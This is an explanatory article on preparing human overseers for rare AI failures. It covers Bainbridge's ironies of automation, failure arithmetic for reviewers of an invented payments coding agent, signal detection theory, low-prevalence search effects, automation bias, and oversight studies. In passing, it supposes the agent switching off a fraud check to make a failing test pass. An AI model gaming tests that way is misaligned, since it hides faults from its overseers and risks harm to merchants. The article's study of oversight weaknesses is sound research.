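# Preparing Human Overseers for Rare Failures They Have Never Experienced

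## Why overseers meet rare failures without experience

Human oversight means having people notice and correct an automated system's failures while it runs. Operators in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have done this for decades. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act now requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems too.

A person with this job is called an overseer. Some overseers approve each output before it takes effect, like a radiologist who signs off a machine-written report. Others monitor a running system and step in when something looks wrong. Others do little until the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do, and then take over. A handover is the passing of control, or of a decision, from the system to a person. Among the ways to step in, *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists taking manual control, overwriting an output, and stopping the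 system and calling in its developers.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) similarly describes effective oversight as having a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By either standard, a person in the approval chain who never prevents any harm does not provide effective oversight.

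To prevent a failure, an overseer has to notice that a case is wrong, understand what is wrong with it, decide what to do, and act in time. Gaube and colleagues describe almost the same sequence as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. If an overseer succeeds at each of the four steps nine times in ten, and the steps are independent, they complete all four only about two times in three. Each step also depends on knowledge people mostly gain by doing the work, such as what a fault looks like, what tends to cause it and which remedies work.

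Organisations often want a person there for failures that hardly ever happen. A rare failure is one so infrequent that a typical overseer will not meet it in ordinary work. An overseer's first failure is the first rare failure they do meet, usually after a long run of correct operation. Until then, everything they have learned on the job comes from cases in which nothing was wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

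*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how overseers come to face rare failures without experience. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and wants to remove them from the plant. The designer automates every task he or she can. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, whether or not people are good at them. In practice they watch the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over themselves.

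Automation has removed the practice that operators need in order to take over. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill deteriorates without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a beginner. Bainbridge adds that when rusty operators see the process swing, they will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their own last action. They also take over when something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than average.

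Operators also lose knowledge they don't use. They work out a response to an unusual situation from what they know about the process, and Bainbridge gives two reasons why someone who only monitors the machine will know too little. First, people retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and she compares unused knowledge to a school subject they passed an exam in and have not thought about since. Second, people acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so they retain little of the theory they learn in a classroom without practical exercises.

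In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and their experience partly hid the problem. Bainbridge reported a worry that the new systems were "riding on their skills". The next generation would start as monitors and never develop those skills.

She reached this conclusion by comparing two plants. In one, alarms go off all day, so operators get plenty of practice at thinking about the process and controlling it. In the other, the automation almost never needs help, so operators get next to no practice and the organisation has to supply it all through training. The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training, which she called "perhaps the final irony". A budget-holder could easily treat a system's reliability as grounds for training people less.

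*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that draws on earlier studies of process operators and of memory but reports no new experiment. Later researchers have measured the loss of skill directly. The argument needs some care when applied to AI. Reading a proposed software change involves no real equivalent of a process operator's manual timing, so the points about knowledge matter more there than those about manual skill. A reviewer who still writes software for some of the week also keeps using the relevant knowledge, unlike the machine-minders Bainbridge described.

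In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the irony does extend to AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own. They describe the evidence as emerging. Much of it concerns habits. Users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and experienced developers come to assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

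### How often a reviewer meets a failure

In an invented example, a payments company's AI agent proposes changes to the company's software, and human reviewers approve or reject each one. Each reviewer sees 200 changes a day, 220 days a year. One change in 50,000 contains a serious failure, and there are 20 equally likely kinds of serious failure. The prevalence, which is the share of cases that contain a failure, is 0.002%.

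A reviewer sees 200 × 220 = 44,000 changes a year. At one failure per 50,000 changes, the expected number of failures is 44,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.88 a year. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in a year is (1 − 1/50,000)^44,000 ≈ e^(−0.88), or about 41%. For any one of the 20 kinds of failure, the expected number is 0.88 ÷ 20 = 0.044 a year, so the chance of seeing none in a year is e^(−0.044), or about 96%, and the average wait is almost 23 years.

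| Years of reviewing | Failures expected | Chance of seeing none | Chance of never seeing a given kind | Kinds seen, on average, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 41% | 96% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 1.2% | 80% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 0.02% | 64% | 7.1 |
| 30 | 26.4 | practically nil | 27% | 14.7 |

After five years, almost every reviewer has had at least one failure appear on screen, but the typical reviewer still has not seen 16 of the 20 kinds. Even after thirty years, longer than anyone will spend reviewing one agent's output, the typical reviewer would not have seen about five kinds.

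Reviewers probably have less experience of failures than the table implies, for three reasons. First, the table counts every failure a reviewer is shown, but reviewers learn only from those they find out were failures. A reviewer who approves a faulty change and never hears the result has, if anything, learned that such changes are fine. Second, failures tend to cluster. A new version of the agent might produce several in a week and then none for years, which leaves more reviewers who have seen none than if failures were spread out at the same average rate. Third, some kinds of failure are less likely than others, so the least common would be rarer than the 0.044 a year.

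With fifty reviewers, the company as a whole would expect 44 failures a year, about two of each kind. It could know a lot about failures that hardly any individual reviewer has met, provided that somebody recognises them and writes them down.

### Why the machine lacks the same experience

Unusual cases make an agent and its reviewer more likely to fail together. Suppose the agent gets one change in 50,000 wrong and reviewers miss one failure in five. Multiplying those rates gives one undetected failure in 250,000 changes, but only if the reviewers' misses are unrelated to whatever made the agent go wrong.

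Machine-learning systems learn from records of past events, and overseers learn from their own work, which gives them a smaller sample of the same world. A situation that rarely arises therefore leaves developers few records to train on and gives overseers little practice in handling it. Suppose a partner bank reverses an entire day's settlements at once. The agent has learned from almost no code that handles this, and the reviewer has never had to think about it, so the agent may write a change that would mishandle the reversal and the reviewer may miss it. If reviewers miss four in five failures like this, one change in 62,500 gets through with such a failure, which is not much better than the one in 50,000 that would get through without reviewers.

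Developers fix the failures that turn up often, so those that remain are disproportionately the ones too rare for anyone to have fixed. Overseers are unlikely to have seen them either.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how this could happen in medicine. A diagnostic system that is usually reliable receives an input unlike its training data. It gives no warning and confidently predicts a low risk of malignancy. A busy clinician, used to the system being right, accepts the prediction and stops considering alternatives. The scenario is hypothetical but based on known weaknesses. It includes a factor missing from the arithmetic above, because the system's confidence is also wrong and so fails to alert the clinician to look harder.

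Some AI failures occur on cases that a person would find ordinary. The overseer then knows the material and lacks only the experience of seeing the system get it wrong. People who understand how payments work can also reason about what a mass reversal should do without having seen one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points to examples in which operators identified errors made by automated systems.

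The same paper notes that, awkwardly, organisations build many AI systems to do better than human experts and then appoint those experts to oversee them. Bainbridge asked, if a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, whose decision should stand when the computer and its human monitor disagree. She called the monitor's job "an impossible task". That seems too strong for the payments reviewer, who may write worse code than the agent on average but still see that a particular change would pay a merchant twice.

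### Failures that have occurred, been predicted, or never been imagined

How far training can make up for missing experience depends on what anyone knows about the failure. Bainbridge's remarks on simulators separate three classes.

A failure can be new to the person on duty even if the organisation has seen it before. The payments company has a record of the faulty change, what it did and how people stopped it, and can show this to a reviewer who has never encountered such a failure. Bainbridge saw a use for simulation here, since it can give trainees experience of improbable events that only the trainer knows about.

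Engineers have predicted other failures without seeing them. They might reason that the agent could one day switch off a fraud check to make a failing test pass. They can mock up such a change, but they have to guess partly at how the rest of the payment system would behave afterwards. Reviewers who practise on a wrong guess may learn the wrong response. Bainbridge cautioned that nobody may know how a system behaves under a fault that is predictable but has not yet happened.

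Trainers cannot simulate failures that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Trainers can teach people to solve problems with the information available, even when some properties of the system are unknown.

AI agents probably increase the number of failures that nobody has imagined. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to handle many uses without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions, or every failure, before deployment. They add that most deployers can't afford to test multi-step behaviour thoroughly. The payments company's list of 20 kinds of failure is unrealistic because it is complete. A list can include only failures that have occurred or that someone has predicted, so a real company would have to assume that its list was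 missing at least one kind.

Which class a failure belongs to changes over time and differs from place to place. Once an incident is recognised, the failure joins the class of those that have occurred, but only for the people who hear about it. One company may never have imagined a failure that another has already recorded in its incident log.

### Measuring how well an overseer detects failures

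Psychologists have a standard vocabulary for the noticing step, called signal detection theory, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. A hit is a failure that the overseer flags, and a false alarm is a sound case that the overseer flags. According to the theory, each case gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and the overseer flags the case if the evidence exceeds a level called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is how well the overseer can tell failures from sound cases, regardless of how readily they flag.

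Suppose that the payments company tests a reviewer on 100 changes, 50 faulty and 50 sound, and that she flags 40 of the faulty ones and 5 of the sound ones. (The counts match a memory experiment in WISE's *Signal Detection*, a statistics tutorial, with software changes in place of remembered items.) Her hit rate H is 0.80 and her false-alarm rate F is 0.10. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulae:

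d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2 = −(0.84 − 1.28) ÷ 2 = 0.22

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 would mean she could not tell faulty changes from sound ones. The location of her criterion is given by c. A c of 0 would mean she favored neither answer, and her small positive value means she leans slightly towards letting changes pass.

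Suppose a colleague has a hit rate of 0.42 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. His d′ is also 2.12, but his c is 1.26. He can tell faulty from sound as well as she can, but he misses more than half of the failures because he wants much stronger evidence before he flags one. A manager who looked only at hit rates would train him to recognise faults, but he needs a reason to flag more readily. Stanislaw and Todorov note that quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift wears on, usually because their criterion has changed rather than their sensitivity. The two causes call for different remedies.

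Someone would understandably drift towards the colleague's setting. At 200 changes a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.10 holds up about 20 sound changes daily, and a rate of 0.01 holds up about two. People also tend to drift that way when failures are rare.

d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence from faulty cases and the evidence from sound cases both follow normal curves with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov say that the equal spread is often doubtful. d′ also cannot be calculated from a hit rate of exactly 0 or 1, where z is infinite. A reviewer who meets one failure in a year will have a hit rate of either 0 or 1, and a reviewer who meets none will have no hit rate. Ordinary work therefore supplies too few failures to show whether a particular reviewer is good at catching them.

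### Automation bias and being out of the loop

Working alongside a machine also exposes the overseer to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine does not flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a definition from Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes the two errors. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, and a commission error when they wrongly follow the aid's output. A payments reviewer makes an omission error by never checking refunds because the agent's summary did not mention them, and a commission error by approving a change that the agent marked as safe when the code on the screen was plainly unsafe.

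*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed drugs for nine simulated patients, receiving correct computer advice for some, incorrect advice for others and none for the rest. In the simplest scenarios, correct advice cut omission errors by 38.3% compared with no advice, and incorrect advice raised them by 33.3%. The commission error rate was 65.8% in those scenarios and 51.7% in the most complex ones. Because the participants were students and met wrong advice far more often than once in 50,000 cases, these percentages are weak evidence of how an experienced reviewer would perform after a year of correct changes.

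*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that both experts and novices become complacent, paying less attention to a system they have come to trust. This happened when other tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The finding qualifies Bainbridge's argument a little, because more hours on the job would not be enough even if the job included more failures.

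An overseer is out of the loop when they have lost track of what the system is doing because the system does the work. *Human control of AI systems* describes operators in this state as slow to identify a problem or unable to respond to it properly, and cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447 between Rio de Janeiro and Paris as illustrations. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An overseer summoned by an alarm does not have that time to prepare. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* expects that people who supervise driverless vehicles from a call centre will have the same difficulty, and will lose precious time working out what has gone wrong before they can help.

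In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat and Seppelt define the term by whether the driver has physical control of the vehicle and how closely the driver is monitoring the situation. That definition does not neatly fit a reviewer who approves an agent's code. Nothing ships at the payments company without a reviewer's consent, so the reviewer is formally in the loop. But the agent chose the approach and wrote the code, and a reviewer with 200 changes to get through may have only a vague idea of what any one of them does.

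Being out of the loop and being inexperienced are different problems that call for different help. A reviewer who knows payment systems thoroughly can still have lost track of the change under review. An inexperienced reviewer may follow that change line by line without knowing what a serious failure looks like.

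## Noticing a failure that almost never happens

A reviewer can have a faulty change on the screen, know what a fault looks like, and still approve it. Her attention may have drifted after hours of reviewing good changes. She may have noticed something slightly odd but wanted more evidence before delaying a release, because odd-looking changes nearly always turn out to be fine. Or she may not have really checked, because she trusted an agent that has been right every time she can remember. It helps to distinguish these causes because a remedy for one may not fix the others. A rest break might restore attention, for example, but would do little for an alert reviewer who is sure the agent is right.

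### Attention during long watches

According to research reviewed in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), people get worse at detecting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Some of the studies the paper cites suggest that nobody can sustain efficient attention for hours.

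Mind wandering, which means thinking about something other than the task, probably accounts for part of this. Estimates of how much of their time people spend mind wandering range from 24% to 60%, and they do it more during monotonous, easy and familiar tasks. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment in which Casner and Schooler had pilots fly the approach to landing in a simulator and asked them at set moments what they were thinking about. Pilots thought about unrelated matters more often when the automation did more of the work and they had no interaction with it. They tended not to use the spare time to plan the rest of the flight.

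An overseer can also pay close attention to the wrong thing. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 crashed in clear weather after its crew, concentrating on a red light in the cockpit, failed to notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

Most vigilance experiments use signals that appear only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening work, the image stays in view until the expert moves on. The vigilance results therefore apply most directly to overseers who monitor a running system, because they can miss a signal for good if their attention lapses for a moment. The payments reviewer can reread a change, but she can still miss a problem if her mind wanders as she reads or she stops too soon.

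### What happens when targets are rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied searches in which the image does stay in view. People looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background. When half of the displays contained a target, they missed 7% of targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later researchers have found the same low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, items in baggage, and cancers in mammograms and images of skin.

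The effect also appears among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases were positive. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the special session, according to the trade report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Some of the gap may come from other differences between a research session and a clinic, but the images were the same and so, presumably, was the readers' knowledge. A payments reviewer who catches 88% of faults in a test where half of the changes are faulty may do much worse in her normal work, where faults are rare.

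Cancer turns up in about three or four of every 1,000 screening mammograms, well over a hundred times as often as a serious failure in the payments example. The closest evidence on much rarer targets comes from a baggage-screening game. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted them in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The comparison is between different items, some of which may have been harder to see, and players also had less practice at recognising the rare ones. Any overseer would have the same lack of practice with rare failures, and each of the 20 kinds of payments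 failure appears in only one change in a million, or 0.0001%.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One common explanation is that they stop looking too soon. A person who rarely finds anything inspects less of each display before answering "nothing here", and so often doesn't look directly at the target. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of radiologists' misses came from this kind of incomplete search. In payments, the equivalent is a reviewer who reads only the first two files of a change and approves all five. In other cases, people look at the target but dismiss it.

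Other misses may be slips of the finger. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people who could correct their last response caught many of their own mistakes. They had got into a rhythm of answering "absent" and responded before they had finished thinking. This is encouraging because a company could easily give reviewers a few seconds to take back an approval. That would help a reviewer who saw the fault just as she clicked, but not one who never read the faulty line.

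The effect has been hard to remove in other experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

Attention and prevalence are also hard to separate. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls, 1,420 times each. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In several analyses, people searching for the rare target also reported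 more mind wandering. Once the researchers took mind wandering into account, knowing the prevalence often added little to their predictions.

Dewis and colleagues do not claim that mind wandering explains the whole effect. The statistical models that left prevalence out usually outperformed those that included it by a small margin, and two decades of research point to other causes as well. The team also assigned prevalence at random but could only ask people about mind wandering, which makes it harder to show that mind wandering caused the misses. Even so, reviewers who miss rare failures may have been thinking about something else, so their manager should not assume that they saw the evidence and judged it too weak.

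### How readily an ideal reviewer would flag

Wanting more evidence when failures are rare is partly correct. The question is how much more, and signal detection theory gives an answer.

Suppose a reviewer has some evidence about a change. The likelihood ratio, LR, is how many times more probable that evidence would be if the change were faulty than if it were sound. Write p for the prevalence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this change is faulty are

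LR × p ÷ (1 − p)

If she lets the change pass, her expected cost is the probability that it is faulty times the cost of a miss. If she flags it, her expected cost is the probability that it is sound times the cost of a false alarm. She should flag it when passing it would cost more on average, which happens when the odds that it is faulty exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Rearranging gives the rule:

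flag when LR > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

At the payments company, p is 1 in 50,000, so (1 − p) ÷ p is 49,999. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the reviewer should flag a change when a faulty change is at least about 50 times as likely as a sound one to produce the evidence.

To see what that means for her hit rate, suppose that her d′ is 2.5 and that the evidence follows two normal curves with the same spread. A likelihood ratio of 50 then corresponds to this criterion:

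c = ln(50) ÷ d′ = 3.91 ÷ 2.5 = 1.56

Her hit rate H and false-alarm rate F follow:

z(H) = d′ ÷ 2 − c = 1.25 − 1.56 = −0.31, so H = 0.38

z(F) = −d′ ÷ 2 − c = −1.25 − 1.56 = −2.81, so F = 0.0024

At 200 changes a day, that is about 0.5 false alarms a day. The ideal reviewer therefore catches about 38% of serious failures and misses the rest. Given what she can see and how bad the company says each kind of mistake is, flagging more changes would do more harm than good.

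| Sensitivity (d′) | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Failures caught | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 100 | 11% | 0.02 |
| 2.5 | 1,000 | 38% | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 10,000 | 73% | 5.8 |
| 3.5 | 1,000 | 74% | 0.4 |

A company that wants to catch more faulty changes can tell reviewers that misses do more harm than they thought, and accept more false alarms. Or it can make reviewers better at telling faulty changes from sound ones. Raising d′ from 2.5 to 3.5 roughly doubles the share caught and slightly reduces false alarms, although that would be a large improvement for anyone.

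Even an overseer who behaved ideally would raise about 107 false alarms a year and catch about one real failure every three years, so only about one flag in 325 would be right. Few people would keep stopping colleagues' releases on that record, and their colleagues might not let them.

These figures are reliable only if their assumptions hold. A false-alarm rate of 0.0024 lies far out in the tail of a normal curve, where small departures from the assumed shape can change the results a lot. A single d′ also averages over very different failures, including some that anybody who read the change would notice and some that almost nobody would.

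### How people depart from the ideal

People in experiments do not follow the rule exactly, and they don't all err in the same direction. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays had one. If they favoured neither answer, their d′ was about 2.95. An ideal observer with that d′ who treated both kinds of error as equally bad would miss 53% of targets at 1% prevalence, but people missed 30%. On this rough calculation, they were less cautious about flagging than the ideal observer.

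For overseers, though, a missed failure and a false alarm are rarely equally harmful, and people seem to do worse at accounting for harm. In the formula, a failure that becomes ten times rarer and ten times more harmful should leave the criterion almost unchanged. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports an experiment in which prevalence affected how people searched more than reward did when the two conflicted. Rewarding some targets more than others still helped people find the rare ones. But telling a reviewer that missing a failure would be disastrous may not make up for how rarely she sees one.

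The researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* thought that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over their tendency to miss rare things. If so, a radiologist can't just decide to search as though cancer were common.

Unlike the ideal reviewer, a real one doesn't know the prevalence and has to guess it from experience. Suppose a few quiet years have wrongly persuaded her that serious failures occur once in 500,000 changes. Even if she applied the rule perfectly, she would then want a likelihood ratio of 500 before flagging, and would catch 11% of failures instead of 38%.

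### Trust after a run of correct outputs

Someone can have a reasonable idea of how rare failures are and still rely on the agent too much. A simple estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of failure next time at 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n successes and no failures. A reviewer who has seen 44,000 correct changes in a year would arrive at about 1 in 44,000, close to the true rate of 1 in 50,000. Her trust in the agent's average performance would be well founded, but she couldn't use that average to tell whether the change in front of her is correct. She goes wrong only if she treats the agent's record as a substitute for reading the code.

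People do seem to make that substitution. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

In the earliest experiment that Gouraud and colleagues cite, from 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues had non-pilots do a simulated flight task with three parts: keeping a moving target aligned, managing fuel and monitoring the engine systems for faults. When participants monitored the engine systems themselves, they detected over 70% of faults. When the monitoring was automated and they had to catch the automation's failures while doing the other two tasks, they detected far fewer. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only job. This suggests that the payments reviewer will catch more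 failures if reviewing is all she does than if she also has messages to answer. However, the participants encountered repeated failures, so the experiment probably understates how hard it is to catch the first one after a long run without any.

Radiologists also follow a machine that is wrong, and experience only partly prevents this. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about four in five mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

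*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience protected readers more. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI, which on some scans marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. With so few readers, the lack of change among the most experienced is weak evidence against the mammography result.

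In both studies, as in the prescribing experiment described earlier, the AI was wrong far too often for the results to show how overseers behave after years without a failure. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a reason for further research and cautions that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such harms are.

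### Physicians overseeing an AI that stops working

A system can also go from reliable to useless while the overseer is using it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians working under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors.

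The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. But it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, then none. On the last ten, the sound and picture also came from different recordings, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Each recording had only two possible answers and the AI was wrong on all of the last ten, so participants disagreed with it 58% of the time there. Yet only 12.5% of them mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed a change. Most of the others had presumably overruled the AI repeatedly without concluding that it was broken.

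That may be the more worrying finding for an organisation that relies on people to report malfunctions. An overseer who corrects one output without reporting it protects one patient or merchant, while the system keeps producing the same failures for everyone else.

Schlicker and colleagues also tested a popular remedy, in which overseers judge each case before they see the AI's answer. Committing to a view first is meant to make them compare the AI's answer with their own instead of simply adopting it. Half of the participants, chosen at random, classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their classification. The other half saw the AI's answer first.

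Judging before seeing the AI's answer brought no overall gain. In the last block, the group that judged first did worse (52%) than the group that saw the AI's answer straight away (65%). The first group's initial judgements had not become less accurate during the experiment, so they were often replacing correct answers with wrong ones.

Their confidence in their own first judgements fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which may explain why they did that. The researchers tentatively suggest that people who had heard that the AI was 96% accurate took disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, who read mammograms on their own and then again with AI, gave similar explanations. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more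 than their initial judgement. When they changed the classification itself, the reasons were more mixed, and sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked.

The payments reviewer can't easily judge first, because there is no code to judge until the agent has written it. The closest alternative might be to write down what a change should do before she opens it, but neither experiment tested that.

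Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, participants working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, so they fell short of the first standard. Later, when the AI was failing, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than unassisted participants, so they fell short of the second. An overseer could thus make a good system slightly worse and still not fully protect people from a bad one.

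The researchers state several limits. Many participants were still in training, although experience did not affect the results. Everyone worked in a quiet room on one part of a diagnosis, with no patient to examine and little other clinical information. The AI got steadily worse and the blocks always came in the same order, so the researchers could not rule out order effects or study a system whose reliability goes up and down. They also could not tell whether the AI's errors or the mismatched sound and picture mainly caused the result in the last block. They expect that real malfunctions may be subtler, and that fatigue and time pressure would make oversight even harder.

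The study has another limit as evidence about rare failures. The AI was wrong once in the first ten recordings, so participants had no long run of correct answers to make them complacent. By the end, it had failed often enough for them to notice a pattern, which a reviewer who gets one faulty change in 50,000 cannot do.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

The closest experiment to the payments reviewer's job is the main study in *Looks Fine to Me*. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

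Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with available results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five more, they investigated a plausible risk that was unrelated to the defect. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognize what it meant.

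In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should have been zero but wasn't. To think of that test, a participant had to suspect refunds in particular. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time and the hardest one 8% of the time. Because the rates varied so widely, the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to how any reviewer would handle a given failure.

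More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the view that people catch failures by knowing the subject, and that time spent using a system that usually works adds little.

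The study also provides limited evidence on how long people stay alert after a failure. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. If that held generally, a single success would undo most of the benefit of seeing a failure, and a reviewer who sees 200 changes a day would lose her added alertness within minutes. But the second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

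The effect of feedback seemed to last longer. After three tasks, participants saw the results of their work, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second. They aimed their checks better and understood the results better, though they did not check more often. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also explain some of the improvement. The payments reviewer rarely gets this kind of feedback in ordinary work.

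Finally, catching a defect took time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Those times include getting the agent to write the code, so they overstate how long a review alone would take. But the payments reviewer, who has 200 changes to review in an eight-hour day, has 2.4 minutes for each.

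## Understanding and acting on a failure met for the first time

Suppose the payments reviewer does notice something odd. The agent describes a change as a tidy-up of the refund code, but the change also alters the table that records which merchants the company has already paid. There may be a harmless reason, such as a renamed column, or the change may make the company pay some merchants twice. The reviewer has never seen the agent make that mistake, and she has about two minutes to work out whether the change is harmless and what to do.

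### Replacing one explanation with another

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) draws on a theory that people interpret situations and new information through an active "frame", a cluster of related knowledge and procedures. Surprise is a mismatch between new information and what they expected. If they can't resolve the mismatch within the frame, they have to switch to another, which Landman and colleagues call reframing. This takes effort and may require deliberate reasoning. People who struggle with it can become confused, lose track of what is happening, or settle on a new frame that is also wrong.

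The reviewer starts by assuming the change is a routine tidy-up. The altered table does not fit, so she looks for a reason a tidy-up might touch it. She will probably find one, because nearly every odd change she has looked into was harmless. To change her mind, she has to consider that the change might cause a double payment, and then find a fact that would tell the two explanations apart. She could follow an already-paid merchant through the new code, because only a faulty change would pay that merchant again. A new column name would not help if she would expect one under either explanation.

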